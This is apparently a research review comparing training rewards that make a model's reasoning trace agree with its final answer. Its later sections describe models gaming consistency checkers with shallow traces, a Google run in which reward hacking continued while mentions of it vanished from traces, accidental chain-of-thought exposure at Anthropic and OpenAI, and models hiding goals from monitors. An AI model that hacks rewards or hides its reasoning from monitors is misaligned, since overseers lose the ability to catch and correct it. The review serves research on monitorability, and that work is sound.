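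The two versions differ most on easy questions. If all eight answers are right and one trace is contradictory, only the consistency scores vary, and normalising the simple sum rescales that variation to a standard deviation of one. The contradictory response gets −2.65. Separate normalisation multiplies this by β, giving −1.32 or −0.13 depending on β. Cao and colleagues think this explains their results with the simple sum, because late in training most groups vary little in correctness and the consistency score dominates the update.

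For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each cell below gives accuracy and then the inconsistency rate:

| Benchmark | Ordinary GRPO | Simple sum | Separate (CORA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 77.8% / 8.1% | 76.1% / 1.2% | 78.2% / 7.4% |
| MathVision | 13.0% / 15.8% | 14.1% / 10.6% | 17.0% / 8.3% |
| MathVista | 67.9% / 9.9% | 68.1% / 0.5% | 69.3% / 6.5% |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1% / 16.3% | 75.3% / 0.6% | 76.6% / 3.4% |
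| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3% / 12.5% | 30.8% / 3.3% | 31.8% / 2.5% |

The simple sum gave the lowest inconsistency on three benchmarks, but its accuracy was below CORA's on all five and below ordinary GRPO's on three. Its lowest inconsistency rates also look implausible. On CVBench, 98.8% of responses were supposedly consistent and 80.5% of those were right, which would make 79.5% of all responses both consistent and right. But only 76.1% of all responses were right. The rate must leave out some responses, probably those from which the judge could not extract a conclusion or answer.

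With CORA, the rewarded-contradiction share fell from 17.1% to 3.7% on PuzzleVQA and from 14.0% to 6.2% on MathVision. However, most of the newly consistent responses on MathVision were wrong. Consistent wrong responses rose by 23.6 percentage points and consistent right ones by 6.4. On CVBench the share stayed at about 5%, roughly estimated from accuracy among consistent responses, as were the rates after ordinary RLVR. The lack of change is not surprising, since β was only 0.05 in this run and the consistency reward was active for only about 100 steps.

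The short active period comes from a schedule. On two of the three training sets, Cao and colleagues multiply p by a weight that fades over time, and they switch the reward off when the weight reaches 0.05. In the formula above, the weight multiplies both p − μ and σ, so it cancels out. If the software follows the formula, the reward stays at full strength until the cutoff. A team that wants a gradual fade could lower β gradually instead.

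CORA lowered inconsistency in all ten comparisons at 7 billion parameters (two models on five benchmarks), but raised it in three of ten at 2 and 3 billion. In the worst case, the 2-billion-parameter model on MathVision, inconsistency rose from 47.0% to 54.8% and accuracy fell from 15.4% to 11.7%. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write incomplete or empty traces, which leave little reasoning for a consistency reward to assess.

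Replacing the classifier with a large judge model did not improve accuracy either. With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, inconsistency on CVBench fell to 6.0%, but accuracy was 75.3%, which was 2.9 points below CORA and 2.4 below ordinary GRPO. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent was also slightly lower, at 71.4% against 72.3%.

Self-Consistency Sampling, the truncation test that Wang and colleagues turned into a reward, also rewards every response. The reward is higher if the model keeps reaching the same answer from a shortened version of its trace. It raised average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks by 0.9 points with GRPO, by about 2 with two variants of REINFORCE++, and by 7.7 with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with the average of the other responses to the same question. The gain varies so much that it probably depends on how well each algorithm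 did without the extra reward. With RLOO, the gain was 3.2 points on a smaller Qwen model and 1.6 on InternVL3-8B. In the main RLOO run, truncation alone added 5.2 points and image noise alone added 5.0.

These accuracy gains are weak evidence about contradictions, because the score doesn't depend on the original final answer. A wrong answer also earns the score if the model repeats that answer every time.

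### Bonuses for right answers

Chen and colleagues avoid paying for consistent wrong answers by giving the bonus only to right ones. The total reward in GRPO-CARE is

$$R_i = r_i^{\text{acc}} + r_i^{\text{fmt}} + \lambda\, r_i^{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{consistent}]$$

where r^acc rewards a right answer, r^fmt rewards correct formatting, and λ is 0.5. A response counts as consistent if a slowly updated copy of the model finds its answer likely enough after its trace, compared with the other right responses.

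If responses 1 to 3 get the bonus, they earn 1.5 each, response 4 earns 1 and the wrong ones earn 0 (leaving out the format reward, which is the same for all). The advantages are +1.15, +0.44 and −0.98 respectively. Training still reinforces response 4, but less than half as strongly as before. Reducing its advantage to zero would require a bonus of 1.33. Response 5's advantage barely changes.

Chen and colleagues tried several alternatives. The accuracies below are averages over their three test sets, weighted by number of questions (4,676 in total). GPT-4.1 judged consistency.

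| Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 50.9% | 57.9% |
| No penalty for departing from the reference model | 54.0% | 70.0% |
| Separate penalties for trace and answer | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Bonus proportional to the likelihood | 54.7% | 80.3% |
| Bonus if the copy reaches the right answer from the trace | 53.4% | 86.4% |
| Bonus for passing the threshold (GRPO-CARE) | 56.0% | 82.4% |

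GRPO-CARE also drops the penalty for departing from the reference model. Consistency rose by 24.5 points overall, and dropping the penalty accounts for 12.1 of them. Dropping the penalty can therefore give about half of this improvement without a consistency reward.

Chen and colleagues applied the penalty only to right answers and compared two versions. Consistency was 61.7% with one penalty for the whole response and 76.8% with separate penalties for the trace and the answer. The run with separate penalties had no consistency reward either. The higher consistency is good evidence for their theory that the usual form of the penalty contributes to contradictions, but accuracy on the hardest test set fell from 49.2% to 47.5%.

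The most consistent model was 2.6 points less accurate than GRPO-CARE. It earned its bonus when the copy of the model, starting from the trace, wrote its own correct answer. Chen and colleagues blame the lower accuracy on the randomness in those new answers.

ACRE, the method from Huang and colleagues, is more generous to wrong answers. The model answers a second time from the same trace after the program has shuffled the options, and the pair of answers sets an extra reward:

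| First and second answer | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Both right | 1 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.9 |
| The same wrong answer twice | 0.3 |
| Two different wrong answers | 0 |

Because of the 0.9, ACRE does little to discourage contradictory right answers. Suppose the question about X were multiple-choice and the second answer always followed the trace. Response 4 would be right the first time and wrong the second, so it would earn 1.9, against 2 for a sound response. Its advantage would be +0.88, barely below the +1.00 of responses 1 to 3. Response 5 would earn 0.9, and its advantage would rise from −1 to −0.40. ACRE's main effect in this group is therefore to reduce the penalty for sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, which was by far the more common mismatch in Huang and colleagues' figures for video questions.

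The shuffle test fails so many sound traces, which is another reason to keep the reward high for a right answer whose trace fails it. Such an answer loses only 0.1.

Huang and colleagues chose these values by accuracy on MMVU. Accuracy was 64.5% when the reward for one right answer was 1.0, 65.6% at 0.9, 63.7% at 0.8 and 63.8% at 0.7, so the best value beat the next best by about a point. They also report the method's gains on MMVU, and most of the gain on video questions comes from that benchmark. Accuracy there rose by 4.8 points over GRPO, compared with 1.5 on TempCompass and 0.3 on VideoMME. The average gain on two mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points.

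### Ranking the right answers against each other

Jia and colleagues have a judge model, gpt-oss-20b, read all the right responses to a question together and sort them into tiers, with ties allowed. A response earns one point for each right response in a lower tier and half a point for each tie. With b_i for the number of responses below it, c_i for the number of ties and K for the number of right responses, its score is

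$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i}{K - 1}$$

The average score is always 0.5, since every pair of responses shares one point. Jia and colleagues subtract this average from the score s_i and add the result to the outcome reward, so a right response earns 0.5 + s_i, which is between 0.5 and 1.5. A wrong response earns 0.

In the group of eight, suppose the judge puts responses 1 to 3 in the top tier and response 4 below them. Each of the three beats one response and ties with two, so its score is (1 + 1) / 3 = 0.667. Response 4 scores 0.

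| Response | Outcome reward | Ranking reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (sound, right) | 1 | +0.167 | 1.167 | +1.23 |
| 4 (contradictory, right) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.93 |

The totals add up to 4, so the mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.54. Training no longer reinforces deriving −11 or writing 10 after it. It still penalizes the sound derivation in response 5 almost as much as before.

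Response 4 lands exactly on zero only because half the group is right. The next table varies the number of right answers, always with one contradictory response among them that the judge ranks last, and with the others tied above it:

| Right answers out of 8 | Contradictory response, outcome only | Contradictory response, with ranking | Sound right response, with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +2.65 | none in the group |
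| 2 | +1.73 | +0.50 | +2.50 |
| 4 | +1.00 | 0 | +1.23 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −0.98 | +0.55 |
| 8 | 0 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

On easy questions, ranking penalizes the contradictory response heavily. It also provides a training signal from groups in which every answer is right, although pipelines that drop such groups would lose this benefit. On the hardest questions, where a single right answer is most likely to be luck, there is no other right response to rank it against, so the lucky response keeps its advantage of +2.65. Ranking also has no effect if all the right responses are contradictory and the judge treats them as equally bad.

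Jia and colleagues compared four rewards on the same data, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Accuracy | Right and consistent | Rewarded-contradiction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% | 3.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 53.6% | 47.4% | 11.6% |
| With step scores | 49.1% | 46.8% | 4.7% |
| With separate judge scores | 53.8% | 52.3% | 2.8% |
| With ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% | 2.1% |

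Ranking scored best in every column, and on four of the five benchmarks it had the highest rate of answers that were both correct and consistent. Here, at least, fewer contradictions did not mean lower accuracy.

The step scores come from a 7-billion-parameter reward model that marks each step true or false, and the reward is the average of these marks. Using these scores kept contradictions down, but accuracy ended where it had started. Jia and colleagues think the reward model became less reliable as the responses moved away from those it was trained to grade. The design of the reward may also have contributed. In a ten-step trace, one step marked false lowers the reward by only 0.1. Wrong answers also receive step scores, so a wrong answer with ten approved steps earns as much as a right answer with none.

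Ranking beat outcome-only training by 7.3 points at the end of training. The outcome-only run had peaked early, at about 51.2% right and consistent, so ranking's gain over that run's best checkpoint is about 3.5 points. The scoring formula doesn't seem to matter much. With three other ways of turning tiers into rewards, the share of answers that were right and consistent stayed between 53.2% and 54.7%, higher than with separate scores.

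Jia and colleagues also found that ranking responses was more consistent than scoring them separately. The mean variance between repeated judgements was 0.016 for ranking and 0.026 for separate scoring. Part of this difference may arise because wrong answers always receive a ranking reward of 0. If half the responses were wrong and the average included them, the variance among right responses would be about 0.032, which is higher than with separate scoring.

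The ranking covers the overall quality of the reasoning, so unlike a consistency score, it can also penalize a flawed trace that agrees with its answer. But the judge receives only text, so it cannot check whether a trace describes the picture correctly.

### Training in stages

Lin and colleagues first reward the model for discussing the answer options one at a time, whether or not its answer is right, so that a consistency checker has judgements to compare with the final answer. This stage takes 15 steps on 500 questions, and they assign the reward by matching simple text patterns. In the main stage they drop this requirement, reward right answers, and penalise a response if the options its trace endorses differ from the final answer or if the checker can find no clear judgement. When they skipped the first stage, the model learned to write short, superficial traces that gave the checker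 few grounds for a penalty.

The full method, CLARity, also rebuilds half of the training questions, starting with the easiest. A program splits each question into one statement per option, and a language model rephrases the statements. The program then regroups them at random under a question such as "Which of the following statements are correct?"

| Training | Law: accuracy | Law: right and consistent | Medicine: accuracy | Medicine: right and consistent |
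|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 58.5% | 45.0% | 63.6% | 57.8% |
| Rebuilt questions only | 56.9% | 47.4% | 65.3% | 62.4% |
| Two stages only | 56.3% | 52.3% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| Both (CLARity) | 56.4% | 54.4% | 66.2% | 63.3% |

In law, most of the gain came from the two-stage training. In medicine, the rebuilt questions accounted for 4.6 of the 5.5 points gained in right and consistent answers, without any consistency reward. They probably helped by making guesses less likely to earn reward. A question with four statements has 15 possible non-empty answers, compared with four for a question with one correct option out of four.

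The law results show the trade-off between consistency and accuracy most clearly. After outcome-only training, the model gave 1,236 right answers, of which 285 had mismatched traces. After CLARity training, it gave 1,192 right answers, of which 42 had mismatched traces. The number of right answers fell by 44, but the number with a matching trace rose from 951 to 1,150.

Some loss of accuracy is to be expected. If a model reaches a right answer through reasoning that its trace does not show, training it to follow the trace will sometimes lead it to a wrong answer. The second model is two percentage points less accurate, which is worse for someone who only needs the final answers, but it is much better for someone who has to read and defend the reasoning, as a lawyer would.

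A small model can do the checking, but very small ones miss most inconsistencies. Measured against the much larger DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found 94% of them, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version found 40% and the half-billion-parameter version 21%. The checker also needs a narrow task. When Lin and colleagues had the same 7-billion-parameter model reward only responses free of any error, the trained law model gave fewer answers that were both correct and consistent (42.0%) than it did with the plain outcome reward. Running the checker raised the time per training step from about 2 minutes to 3.5.

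### Changing which tokens get the credit

All these methods still give one advantage to the whole response. An alternative is to decide separately what the trace and the answer should learn from it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, leave the answer out of the update altogether. Without the usual limits on step size, the contribution of response i to the gradient is

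$$\sum_t m_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t})$$

where o_{i,t} is the t-th token and m_{i,t} is 0 for tokens inside the answer box and 1 for all others.

For response 4, the mask removes the most harmful part of the update, which directly taught the model to write 10 in the box after deriving −11. But the derivation of −11 still gets an advantage of +1, and so would a closing sentence such as "so the answer is 10", because it also lies outside the box. For response 5, the mask removes the deserved penalty on the slip but keeps the undeserved one on the sound derivation. Training then does little to strengthen or weaken the link between trace and answer.

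Ye and colleagues designed the mask for a different problem, which arises when a model is trained without correct answers and each response is rewarded according to how many others in its group agree with it. The model can earn more reward by making a popular answer ever more likely, until it gives the same answer to everything. The mask prevented this collapse. On Qwen2.5-7B, their full method averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 42.2% without the mask and 43.9% for ordinary training with correct answers. Training was also stable when the answer tokens kept 25% of the credit, but accuracy declined slowly at 50% and collapsed at 75%.

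Ye and colleagues tested the mask only with these votes as the reward, not with correct answers, and did not report an inconsistency rate. The case for using the mask against contradictions is therefore theoretical. With a reliable detector, a team could instead mask the trace in responses like number 5, so that the penalty falls only on the wrong last line, but none of these studies tried that.

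In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) keep one reward per response but make it depend on the trace and the answer together. Their models receive a photograph and a stated need, such as "I need to sit down", and must draw a box around a suitable object. The usual reward is the overlap between the drawn box and the correct one, from 0 to 1. A model can earn this reward even when its trace picks a different object from the one it boxes.

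Their method, Rita, adds a thinking reward T, which is the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of the correct answer after its own trace. It also adds a product of the trace and answer scores, (overlap − 0.1) × T. With all weights at 1, and leaving out a reward for format, the total simplifies to

$$R = \text{overlap} + T\,(0.9 + \text{overlap})$$

This gives four typical cases:

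| | Box fits (overlap 0.9) | Box misses (overlap 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace supports the correct object (T = 0.8) | 2.34 | 0.72 |
| Trace does not (T = 0.2) | 1.26 | 0.18 |

The lower-left case, which resembles response 4, earns about half as much as a response with sound reasoning and a correct boxed answer. The upper-right case, which resembles response 5, earns more than a wrong answer after bad reasoning. Rita therefore moves the reward for both mismatches in the right direction.

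The parts of the reward do not work equally well alone. Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each combination and tested it on 5,000 ordinary and 5,000 unusual requests. The table shows how often the model both drew a correct box and named the correct object:

| Reward | Ordinary requests | Unusual requests |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap only | 61.4% | 54.4% |
| With the product | 61.2% | 54.0% |
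| With the thinking reward | 62.3% | 55.6% |
| With both | 63.7% | 56.5% |

When the box misses, overlap − 0.1 is negative, so a trace that supports the correct object loses more (−0.08 in the example) than one that does not (−0.02). This may be why the product did not help by itself. The thinking reward more than makes up for the difference.

Scoring the probability of the correct answer raised the rate of correctly named objects on ordinary requests from 83.7% to 85.1%, while scoring the probability of the model's own answer lowered it to 83.1%. Scoring the model's own answer also rewards confident mistakes. GRPO-CARE avoids this by scoring only correct responses.

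These tests take the object's name from a label in the final answer, so the figures do not directly measure whether the trace's text agrees with the box. Rita needs one extra pass through the model per response and some more memory, but no judge or new text.

### Choosing by answer format, model size and budget

These teams used different models, data and judges, so the sizes of their gains do not show which method is best. But the methods differ in the settings where they can work.

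ACRE cannot be used for open-ended answers because it needs options to shuffle, and Wang and colleagues trained and tested their sampling method only on multiple choice. Ranking and CORA's classifier work with any answer that a program can check. In mathematics, the evidence is better for ranking than for the classifier, which misses about a quarter of inconsistent traces there. Rita's product suits answers with a graded score, such as the overlap of two boxes.

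Rebuilding multiple-choice questions so that guessing earns less reward is a sensible first step. It needs no judge during training, and in medicine it brought most of the benefit. If contradictions remain common, as they did in law, Lin and colleagues' checker is a good choice for questions with several correct options because it compares the full set of options that the trace supports.

The evidence for a consistency reward is weaker below 7 billion parameters. CORA's results at 2 and 3 billion were mixed. CLARity raised the share of answers that were both correct and consistent from 17.5% to 33.9% in a 3-billion-parameter law model, but Lin and colleagues give no outcome-only run at that size for comparison. Rita worked at 3 billion, but on a task with short answers and with a model that had already learned the format from examples. None of these teams trained a model above 8 billion parameters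 with a consistency reward.

Much of the remaining choice between methods depends on how many judge calls a run can make. Suppose a run has 300 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight responses per question. Scoring each response separately takes 307,200 judge calls. Ranking takes at most 38,400, though each call has to cover several traces. If that is still too many, a classifier needs only one pass through a small network per response, but training it first requires tens of thousands of labels. GRPO-CARE needs neither labels nor a judge, but it needs memory for a second full-sized model.

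A team with no budget can still remove the penalty for departing from the reference model and then measure consistency again. This worked well for Chen and colleagues, but they report it for only one set of video questions, so it may work less well elsewhere.

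## Checking that the reasoning improved and not only its appearance

A fall in the inconsistency rate means that more traces agree with their final answers. It doesn't show whether the model changed its answers to follow its reasoning or changed its reasoning to suit its answers. Take response 4 again, which derives −11 and boxes the correct answer, 10. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a consistent trace earns another 0.5. The model could change this response in several ways:

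| Change to response 4 | Outcome reward | Consistency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Boxes −11 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Derives 10 correctly | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Invents a step that turns −11 into 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Drops the derivation and asserts 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Admits that the derivation failed and that 10 is a guess | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Boxing −11 is the only change that makes the answer follow the existing reasoning, and it earns less reward than the original contradictory response did. For response 5, which derives 10 but boxes −11, boxing 10 to match the trace earns the most. The repair that earns more therefore depends on whether the trace or the boxed answer is right. Cao and colleagues found that the final answer of an inconsistent response is right more often than the answer its reasoning implies, so changing the trace will usually earn more than changing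 the answer.

Their results on PuzzleVQA fit this. After ordinary GRPO, 62.6% of responses were right and consistent, 12.9% were right but inconsistent, and 3.6% were wrong and inconsistent. If the model had kept these traces and given the answers they supported, its accuracy could not have exceeded 66.2%. The model trained with the consistency reward reached 76.6%, with only 3.4% of responses inconsistent, so its traces must be different, though not necessarily better. Many of the old traces probably named no option, and adding a closing sentence with the answer would have been enough for most of them to pass the consistency check.

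### Shallow traces that pass the check

Lin and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a model can game a consistency reward. They distinguish explicit traces, in which the model analyses the options in detail, from "as-a-whole" traces, in which it argues for a conclusion without going through the options. An as-a-whole trace contains few judgements that their consistency checker could flag. If each judgement independently had a 5% chance of clashing with the final answer, a trace with four judgements would risk a penalty 19% of the time, compared with 5% for a trace with one.

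As-a-whole traces became less common during the short first stage, which rewards discussing each option. They slowly returned in the main stage and then levelled off. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to save detailed analysis for questions that need it. Without the first stage, as-a-whole traces kept increasing, and a judge model rated the shorter responses lower in quality. The researchers suspect that the model may have concealed complex reasoning to avoid penalties, but the traces would also have become shorter if it had stopped doing that reasoning.

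Weak checkers made the problem worse. With a 1.5-billion-parameter checker, which missed most inconsistencies, the model wrote simpler, more superficial traces. A checker based on fixed text patterns lowered accuracy by 11.4% and led to short responses built around the patterns.

The full method shows no sign of this damage, but the evidence that it improved the reasoning is weak. Qualified lawyers and doctors rated samples of 50 responses on a five-point scale. The score for logical correctness was 3.0 in law and 3.5 in medicine with outcome-only training, and 3.1 and 3.8 with the full method. If individual ratings vary by about one point, differences of up to 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

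### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

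During training, hacking-related terms in the traces became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the traces would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% figure is based on word counts, so it overstates how many hacks the model stopped mentioning. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the traces, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from one pair of runs.

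A consistency reward resembles this penalty in that it also scores what the model writes, so the model can raise its score by changing what it writes without changing what it does. Google's penalty discouraged the model from admitting a shortcut, but a consistency reward should not, because a trace that plans to hard-code the test results is consistent with code that does so. It would penalise a trace that plans an honest solution before hard-coded output, but not one too vague to reveal the shortcut.

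This difference depends on the detector. In the last row of the table above, the model admits that it is guessing. A detector that misses late corrections would treat −11 as the conclusion and withhold the reward, so the model would lose 0.5 for the admission. A judge that ranks traces by overall quality, as in Jia and colleagues' method, would probably rank the admission below a polished derivation with an invented step. In both cases the reward would discourage honesty, much as Google's penalty did.

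### Traces exposed to the reward at Anthropic

Anthropic has disclosed several cases in which the system that assigns rewards could see traces it was not supposed to judge. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* brings them together:

| Model | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | traces exposed, apparently because Anthropic had no clear policy against it |
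| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, from a separate technical error |

According to comments under the Redwood Research post, the second error also affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and a much smaller share for Opus 4.8. It occurred only in graphical-interface tasks, office tasks and a few science and mathematics environments.

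The AI safety organisation Redwood Research credits Anthropic for reporting the errors but thinks their repetition suggests unreliable processes. It estimates that a few hours of work would have revealed the problem in the 4.6 models, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process to prevent it in later ones. It also notes that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on readable traces, so protecting them was not a top priority.

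It is unclear how much harm the exposure did. One commenter argued that it should have had no effect, because the reward in such tasks depends on whether the model completes them, not on what it writes in the trace. Another replied that a reward model would naturally give a lower score to a trace that states an intention to cheat. The answer depends on the reward models' scoring instructions, which outsiders don't know. When the exposure fell sharply between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, tests of monitorability and covert misbehaviour showed no significant change. The effect may therefore have been small, or too specific for those tests to detect.

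### Should training put pressure on the trace?

The best argument for rewarding consistency is that traces do not stay reliable when developers leave them alone. Outcome-only training made contradictions more common in several of the runs described earlier. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, show a related problem when the outcome reward itself is flawed. They trained three open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on rewards that conflicted with the instructions:

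- for exceeding a word limit instead of respecting it;
- for preferring a Gemini response to a Claude response that people had rated equally good;
- for writing code that passed some tests but failed others.

The rewards did not depend on the traces. After training, the models hacked the reward in 87% of responses on average, but a monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of these hacks. In the word-limit task, the traces mostly discussed staying within the limit, while the outputs could be three times too long. Comparing each trace with its output would have exposed this mismatch, so a reward for consistency between them could plausibly have helped.

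There is also evidence that pressure on the trace can make a model use it more. For example, Gambashidze and colleagues' image judge came to depend on its trace only when the listener contributed to its reward. Yu and colleagues argue that a clear trace helps people locate errors and decide whether to trust an answer, which is useful even when nobody suspects the model of cheating.

Google's result and earlier work support keeping all pressure off the trace. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that adding a trace monitor to the reward can produce more capable and better-aligned agents if the optimisation is light. But Yan and Hewitt list it among several studies in which pressure from a monitor made traces less monitorable. They also cite work in which traces became obfuscated because the reward for the trace conflicted with the reward for the output. A consistency reward creates that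 conflict whenever a right answer follows a trace that supports a wrong one.

In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses a similar accident at OpenAI, Redwood Research adds that the harm could matter even if it is too small to measure. Suppose a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goals while its average monitorability score stayed the same. Developers would lose evidence of the problem, and later models trained on this one's outputs might inherit it. Redwood considers such suppression plausible but unlikely in OpenAI's case, at perhaps 3%, and accepts that the available evidence removes most of the worry.

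The same review warns against relying on a ban. Rewarding the output can also change how a model writes its traces, and a model fine-tuned on an older model's traces can inherit the faults in those traces. These effects may well be larger than the effect of a small accidental exposure. For instance, Redwood Research suspects that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models mainly because Claude models do not distinguish strongly between thinking and output, so training on the output affects both.

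Whether to reward consistency should depend on what people use the traces for. A consistency reward suits readers who need the argument to support the conclusion, such as lawyers. The case for keeping the reward off the trace is stronger when the traces are used to catch an agent cheating. Google's run shows harm from a related kind of pressure, and the teams that trained with consistency rewards do not report testing whether a monitor still caught misbehaviour afterwards.

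### Middle courses

A team can filter contradictory responses out of its training data without changing the reward. Filtering still favours traces that pass the detector, but only to a limited degree. If the filter keeps 80% of responses, no habit can become more than 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as common in the data, so a single round is fairly safe. Over ten rounds, each using responses from the latest model, the limit rises to 1.25¹⁰, or about nine times, and the filter begins to act like a reward.

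Using the detector only for measurement puts even less pressure on the reasoning trace. If contradictions increase, the team can rebuild its multiple-choice questions, correct wrong labels, remove the penalty for departing from the reference model, or stop training earlier. None of these changes rewards a particular way of writing. But if the team trains twenty versions and keeps the one with the fewest flags, it also selects for contradictions the detector misses, so the final check needs a different detector.

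Yan and Hewitt change the prompt instead. They collect responses with high and low rewards from a training run and use a language model to describe what seems to earn a high reward. They keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward and add it to the prompts during training. The models began to state their aim openly, in one case writing "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure.

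Describing a flawed reward makes the flaw visible but doesn't correct it, since the model still learns to write the buggy code. For outcome labels, the description might be "only the boxed answer counts". A model that knows this might admit that it guessed instead of inventing a step, but Yan and Hewitt did not test this.

Teams that don't want the reasoning trace to affect the reward should confirm that it doesn't. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random inputs to the reward model. If 8% of inputs contain a trace, the chance of finding at least one is over 99.9%. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%. To catch such rare errors, a program can replace only the trace in many stored responses and check whether the reward changes. If the reward model's scores vary slightly between runs on the same input, the program needs to compare the change with that variation.

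### A procedure for checking the result

To measure the effect of a consistency reward or filter, a team needs to compare the starting model, a model trained on outcomes only, and a model trained with the reward or filter. The outcome-only model is needed because Xiong and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR can itself change how easy a model is to monitor. All three models should answer the same held-out questions at the sampling temperature used in training.

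| Check | Reasoning improved | Mainly its appearance changed |
|---|---|---|
| A detector not used in training | flags fall about as much as with the training detector | flags fall much less |
| People read a sample | more sound derivations | more invented steps and bare assertions |
| Share of inconclusive traces | steady or lower | rises as contradictions fall |
| Trace length on equally hard questions | similar or longer | much shorter |
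| Edited or shortened traces | answers change with the trace | answers stay the same |
| Monitor tested on known misbehaviour | catches at least as much | misses more |

The second detector should work differently from the one used in training. A classifier trained on GPT-5's labels and a GPT-5 judge would make many of the same mistakes, whereas a blind reader built on another model should share fewer of them. Lin and colleagues sensibly trained with a Qwen checker and evaluated with DeepSeek-V3. They also compared DeepSeek-V3 with a human reader on 100 responses per domain, and the average correlation was 0.61. If each flagged 30 of 100 responses, that correlation would mean they agreed on about 22 of the 30. A second detector can therefore show that the first one's result is wrong, but it can't replace human reading.

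Human readers should review a sample of correct responses from the different models, in random order and without knowing which model wrote each one. They should note whether each trace derives the answer soundly, forces it with an unjustified step, states it without support, or identifies it as a guess. With 200 responses per model, a rise in forced answers from 5% to 12% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. More answers identified as guesses would help monitoring, even though the reasoning itself had not improved.

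If contradictions fall from 12% to 4% while inconclusive traces rise from 5% to 13%, the model has probably learned to avoid stating a conclusion in its reasoning. Trace length is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues found that traces that grew longer in training also tended to gain in causal importance and sufficiency, but a model can pad a trace, and short traces are enough for easy questions. Comparing length among equally hard questions avoids mistaking a change in difficulty for a change in style.

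Replacing the trace with a fixed sentence shows whether the model still needs the trace to reach its answer. Yu and colleagues' truncation test shows how early in the trace the model settles on that answer. Settling early is less worrying when the question is easy.

Changing only the last line of the derivation is less informative, because a model can pass by copying that line. A stricter test changes a number early in the derivation, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. If the model relies on its written steps, it should either carry the changed number through to a new answer or explicitly correct it. If it returns to the original answer without a correction, the written steps probably did not produce that answer.

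Testing whether a monitor can still catch cheating by reading the traces requires misbehaviour that a program can identify from the output alone, such as code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. If the program relied on the traces, a model that had learned to hide its cheating there would appear to have stopped. The team compares the share of cheats the monitor catches before and after training, at the same false-alarm rate. With 100 cheats per model, a drop from 60 caught to 45 is just beyond what chance would explain. If the model cheats as often as before but the monitor catches a smaller share, the training has made the traces less useful, even if every consistency measure improved.

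In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn that monitorability may be fragile under different training procedures, so a result from one pipeline may not hold for another. They released the code for the score, most of their test data, and a filter that makes the hint tests less sensitive to questions on which noise dominates.

A sample of 200 traces is too small to detect rare disclosures reliably. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one trace out of 1,000 before training, the sample would most likely contain no such trace. A 95% chance of seeing one would require about 3,000 traces. Even with that many, finding none after training could mean that the model had lost the goal or had stopped writing about it.
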